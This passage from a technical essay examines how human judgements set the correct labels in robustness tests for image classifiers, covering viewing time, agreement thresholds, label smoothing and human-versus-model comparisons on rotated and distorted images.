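Two other recent methods learn or choose transformations while the classifier trains. *LieAugmenter* (2025) learns continuous transformations such as rotation together with the task. It can also detect that a dataset has no such symmetry, which is useful when a developer would otherwise assume one. *ActiveAugment* picks the transformations that are currently most informative for the network and trains it to keep the classes separate. Like any search for hard cases, it may favour changes that invalidate the label.

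### Allowing "no label", and changing the label

A tester can relabel each transformed image instead of limiting the transformation, and accept "nothing recognisable" as a label. The tester then drops the unrecognisable images or expects the model to decline to answer. This fits the definition of the oracle best, but it gives up the main advantage of synthetic tests, which is reusing the original labels. The digit study needed 4,000 answers from 40 people to determine the labels of a few hundred altered images. A model that is allowed to decline can also avoid difficult images that people would recognise, so its score means little without the share of images it declined.

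A program can do part of this work. Urbano and colleagues use their learned ranges to flag images in unusual poses, and a person could then check those images. Flagging alone can't replace the oracle, since it would also exclude the upside-down stop sign.

The other possibility is to keep the transformed image and correct its label. This avoids the bias in the theorem of Balestriero and colleagues, which arises only if the label stays the same when it should change. The correction is easy when the rule for the new label is known. For example, a program that turns a 6 upside down can change the label to 9. For most crops, nobody knows the new label in advance, so developers lower the label's confidence instead. With ten classes, a harsh crop of a dog might get a target of 73% for dog and 3% for each of the other nine classes.

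*Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) tested this idea, using human vision data and other models' accuracy to decide how far to lower the confidence. Lowering the confidence helped mainly when one kind of transformation dominated the training, but many current training recipes combine several.

Lowering the confidence also marks the old label as doubtful without identifying the correct one. If a car is cropped to its wheel, the correct target is "wheel", but moving 30% of the confidence from "car" evenly to the other 999 ImageNet classes gives "wheel" only 0.03%.

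## Which human judgement should count as correct

To check whether O(x') = O(x), somebody has to look at the changed picture. Hu and colleagues asked crowd workers who saw it for a fifth of a second. Tramèr and colleagues gave a digit a new label if 70% of people agreed on it, and Dong and colleagues used their own judgement to limit the viewpoints. These methods can give different answers for the same picture because people recognise more when they can look longer or choose from fewer labels, and because they don't always agree.

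### The same objects at three viewing times

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, measured how much viewing time affects recognition. They rendered 3D models of 51 objects, each from a different ImageNet class, upright and in 180 random rotations. The network EfficientNet labelled the rotated pictures, and for each object the researchers kept one rotated pose that it labelled correctly and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six of the objects, so the set has 51 upright pictures, 51 rotated ones that it labelled correctly and 45 that it got wrong, for a total of 147.

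Half of the 24 observers saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering noise followed, to interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. The observers then chose between the correct label and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's guesses. Later they saw the same pictures without a time limit and took two seconds on average. No observer saw an object in more than one pose, because an upright view would have revealed what the rotated object was.

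Five image classifiers and seven vision-language models chose between the same labels. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best classifier | 100 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
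| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With only two labels to choose from, guessing is right 50% of the time. If people either recognise an object or guess, a score of p means they recognised a share of 2p − 1. By this estimate, people recognised 98% of the rotated objects without a time limit, 77% at 150 milliseconds and 40% at 40 milliseconds. The labels can also help people recognise an object. Ollikka and colleagues point out that someone puzzled by a rotated stretcher may see it differently after reading the choices "stretcher" and "matchstick". People might therefore have named fewer of the objects without the labels.

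Ollikka and colleagues warn that choosing pictures that a network gets wrong may bias the test against networks. On the poses that EfficientNet had recognised, the five classifiers averaged 80.0% and SWAG reached 82%, while people with unlimited time were almost always right. On the poses that EfficientNet had misclassified, the classifiers averaged 54.2%. The selection therefore accounts for only part of the gap between people and networks. Some bias remains even in the easier half, because the wrong labels there are also ones that a network scored as plausible.

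The model scores are now out of date, and Gemini's may have been too high to begin with, because the 3D objects were available online and could have been in its training data. Tests of 2026 models cover different tasks. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) compared six leading systems with published human scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.6 on reasoning about 3D scenes and multiple views, where people scored 94.1, and 77.0 on visual recognition, where people scored 98.9. They deliberately chose benchmarks that are still hard for models, so these gaps are probably larger than on ordinary photographs.

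The gap was much larger in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks include counting the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%, and the best model tested, the older GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. In the turntable test of Wang and colleagues, nine open models averaged 28.5% on predicting which view a further rotation would produce. None of these tests repeats the experiment on naming objects in unusual poses, so they don't show whether that gap has closed.

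### A glance or a careful look

Giving people less time to view an image can make the test easier for the model, because fewer changes count as ones that people tolerate. Hu and colleagues permit changes until people do significantly worse. Suppose a tester applies this rule to the rotated objects. When people see each image for 150 milliseconds, their accuracy falls from 98.0% for upright objects to 88.4% for rotated ones, so the rule excludes the unusual poses and no network has to recognise them. Without a time limit, people's accuracy doesn't fall, so the rule permits those poses, and a classifier that gets 67% of them right fails.

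A limit on how much an image may change should be stricter when people see each image for 200 milliseconds than when they have unlimited time, but how much stricter depends on the kind of change. *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation make object recognition harder* (2016) varied the size, position and rotation of objects and found no considerable difference between two short exposure times. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) used minimal images, which are small patches that contain barely enough of an object to recognise it. People recognised more than half of them after one second, but still did better with unlimited time than with two seconds. No single correction can therefore convert a limit for frost or blur measured at 200 milliseconds into one measured with unlimited viewing time.

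Hu and colleagues chose the short exposure to make the comparison with machines fair. An ordinary classifier computes its answer in a fixed number of steps, without returning to the image. A person who sees a picture for 200 milliseconds can't look around it either, since the eyes usually need about 250 milliseconds to start moving. Short exposures also save time. Hu and colleagues calculate that 5,000 judgements take 1,000 seconds of viewing, excluding the time people need to answer.

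But people who have only a glance don't see as a network does, even when their scores are similar. Ollikka and colleagues compared the errors of the two groups using a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two observers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. On rotated objects, the classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with the errors of people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds. All the classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people got it right. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the classifiers could tell them apart.

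The argument for showing people each picture only briefly is also weaker when the model can spend more time on it. Rasheed and colleagues found that more reasoning improved GPT-6 Astra's results on some tasks, at up to 13 times the cost. It would be odd to compare such a model only with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

The case for giving people unlimited time is that O(x) is supposed to be the correct label, and people who only glance at a picture may get it wrong. Hu and colleagues note that the people who labelled the original datasets took as long as they needed. Hu and colleagues' requirement therefore uses careful judgements to decide which answers are correct and quick ones to decide how far a picture may change. This makes sense as a minimum standard, since a network should at least handle the changes that people can handle at a glance. But a quick judgement can't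 establish that a picture has no correct label.

A minimum standard could take its time limit from the job. For example, a driver travelling at 50 km/h who can first read a sign from 40 metres away has about three seconds before passing it. *SATBench* (2022) offers a way to measure performance under such a deadline. The picture stays on the screen, and people have to answer when they hear a beep, the timing of which changes between blocks of trials. This limits the time for deciding as well as for looking, whereas Ollikka and colleagues flashed the picture briefly and then let people think for as long as they liked.

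### How many people have to agree

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, collected 200,382 judgements on 4,771 photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet. They showed each photograph at six durations, from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds, to seven people per duration. Participants chose from 50 labels. A photograph counted as recognised at a given duration if at least four of the seven people chose the correct label.

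Requiring four correct answers out of seven is strict when people choose among 50 labels. If all seven people guessed, three would be right in only about one photograph in 3,800, yet a photograph with three correct answers counts as unrecognised. With two labels, at least three out of five people would be right half the time by guessing. The share of votes needed for a label therefore has to depend on how many labels people can choose from.

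A high agreement threshold makes the label more certain but removes difficult pictures. Mayo and colleagues warn that datasets built by quick agreement among several people probably contain too few hard images. They estimate that nearly 90% of current benchmark scores come from images that are easy for people. A robustness test that keeps only pictures with unanimous labels would have the same problem, since snow and darkness are most likely to make people disagree in the cases that are hardest for a model.

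Disagreement also grows as pictures get harder. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put 65 combinations of distortion and strength on one scale of difficulty:

difficulty score = (average log-odds of a correct answer on distorted pictures − the same on originals) / standard deviation on originals

The score becomes more negative as people do worse. People did significantly better than chance in 54 of the 65 conditions. In the other 11, they did not, and they also agreed much less about which pictures they got right. Xu and colleagues leave these 11 conditions out when they compare models with people, because there is no meaningful human standard. However, the data come from earlier experiments that showed each picture for 200 milliseconds. People might have recognised some of these pictures with more time, so the results don't prove that the oracle should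 return ⊥.

### Who does the looking

Mayo and colleagues repeated part of their online experiment with 12 people in a laboratory. With 10 seconds per picture, the laboratory group was almost always right and scored about 10 percentage points higher than the online workers, who were probably more distracted. At 17 milliseconds, the online workers were about twice as accurate as the laboratory group, probably because slow monitors showed them the pictures for longer. Online experiments can therefore underestimate people's accuracy at long exposures and overestimate it at very short ones. Comparing changed pictures with originals, as Hu and colleagues do, should cancel part of this error, since distraction affects both.

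Careful crowd workers aren't enough for tasks that need training. Rasheed and colleagues list a human score of 82.0 for pathology images, compared with 57.1 for a specialised model and 23.8 for the best general one. The models could often find a cell nucleus but not identify its type, and an untrained person would probably have the same difficulty. It is reasonable to ask people who can do the task on clear pictures, such as any driver for a snowy speed limit sign, or a pathologist for whether a change of stain has hidden a cell's type.

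### When people fail but the answer is known

Sometimes the tester knows the correct label even though people can't tell it from the picture. The ObjectNet photographers took pictures of objects in their own homes, so they knew what the objects were. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that some of these are extremely difficult for people to recognise, including a tennis racket. The tester also knows the label of a foggy picture made from a clear one. If a model mislabels a picture that people can't recognise either, the tester has to decide whether to count an error.

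One argument for using the true answer as the correct label, even when people would get it wrong, is that a car needs to know the actual speed limit, not what a person would have guessed. People can also be worse judges than machines. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), 1,667 adults and 19 models judged whether portraits were real. Whether a portrait is real depends on how it was made, so using the majority vote as the correct label would penalise a model for being right when most people were wrong.

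No model can recover information that the picture doesn't contain, such as a number hidden by dense fog. The original label can also be wrong for the changed picture. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) includes images that can be read differently after a half-turn. For these, a person's reading of the turned image is a better standard than the original label.

If people can't label a changed image, that is a good reason to look at it more closely, but it doesn't prove that the image has no correct label. A network may use clues that people miss, as Li and colleagues suspect theirs did after further training. But such a clue might come from the program that made the change and be missing from real photographs. Success on photographs of real fog would be much better evidence than success on simulated fog.

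Until such evidence exists, a tester could report these pictures separately. A model would get credit for giving the known answer, but declining to answer wouldn't make it fail a minimum requirement. This would excuse only the classifier, and only for that picture. A car might have earlier frames or infrared images that show the sign clearly, so its maker couldn't defend a crash by showing that people also failed to read one camera image.

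### Robust models with unfamiliar categories

People can also agree with each other about a picture while robust models disagree. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for such pictures using four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes. For each pair of classifiers, a program adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one classifier was confident that the picture showed, for example, a lion and the other was confident that it showed a race car. They made 1,008 pictures this way, using eight classes. Sixty people chose between the two labels without a time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

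The classifiers matched an individual person's answer 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other nine people matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers gave the same answer only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

This result follows partly from the design, because the two classifiers always disagree. Exactly one of them matches each answer, so the four scores must average 50%. The experiment shows that none of the four classifiers matched people's answers better than the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier with human-like categories scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

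The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are stronger evidence of a gap. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that resisted pixel changes better did not agree with people significantly more often. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because the search picked pictures that confuse robust classifiers and there was no similar search for pictures that confuse people.

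Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, also found differences on altered photographs. They used about 83,000 human answers to pictures with 12 kinds of change and 16 possible labels to examine whether confusions went mainly in one direction, as when a viewer often calls a cat a dog but rarely calls a dog a cat.

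| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes with unequal confusions | 71.2% | 53.5% |
| Average difference in those pairs, in points | 4.2 | 14.1 |

People's errors slightly favoured one direction in many pairs, whereas networks' errors favoured one direction much more strongly but in fewer pairs. Training on one kind of distortion, or on several kinds of noise, reduced the average difference to 3.0 and 2.5 points respectively, below the human level. But the share of unequal pairs stayed at 50.3% and 58.3%, so the networks' errors still didn't match the human pattern.

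The first row of the table is less reliable than the second, because a difference of one answer makes a pair unequal and the share of unequal pairs grows with the number of answers. The pattern in the second row also holds for individuals. Each person's average was between 2.4 and 4.3 points, compared with 12.1 to 15.4 for ordinary networks and networks trained on distorted pictures from the start.

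The kinds of mistakes a model makes matter for safety even if it is as accurate as people. Reading an unclear "30" sign as "80" is more dangerous than the reverse, and a model might make the dangerous mistake far more often than people do. Neither correctness preservation nor a limit based on human accuracy would detect this difference.

### What a human experiment would have to measure

An adequate experiment would draw changed pictures at random from the transformation being tested, without using a network to choose them. Different people would judge the original and each changed version. They would see the pictures for a fifth of a second, for as long as the real task allows, or for as long as they want. Comparing these conditions would show how much the limit depends on viewing time.

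Participants would first have to show that they can do the task on clear pictures. They would then choose from the full list of labels, with "cannot tell" as an option, and say how confident they are. The experiment would record which label they chose, because a count of correct answers doesn't show which mistakes people make. Showing some pictures twice would help distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. Reznik and colleagues showed each participant 30 pictures twice.

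Five judgements per picture, the number that Hu and colleagues collected, are too few. If 80% of people would choose a label, the standard error of the measured share is 18 percentage points with five people and 9 points with 20. Showing 1,000 pictures to 20 people at each of three viewing times would take 60,000 judgements, less than a third of the number that Mayo and colleagues collected.

The published data should include the share of people who chose each label at each viewing time. A car maker could then require its system to recognise every sign that 95% of drivers can read in three seconds. A researcher looking for the point at which a picture no longer has a correct label could use the answers people gave without a time limit.
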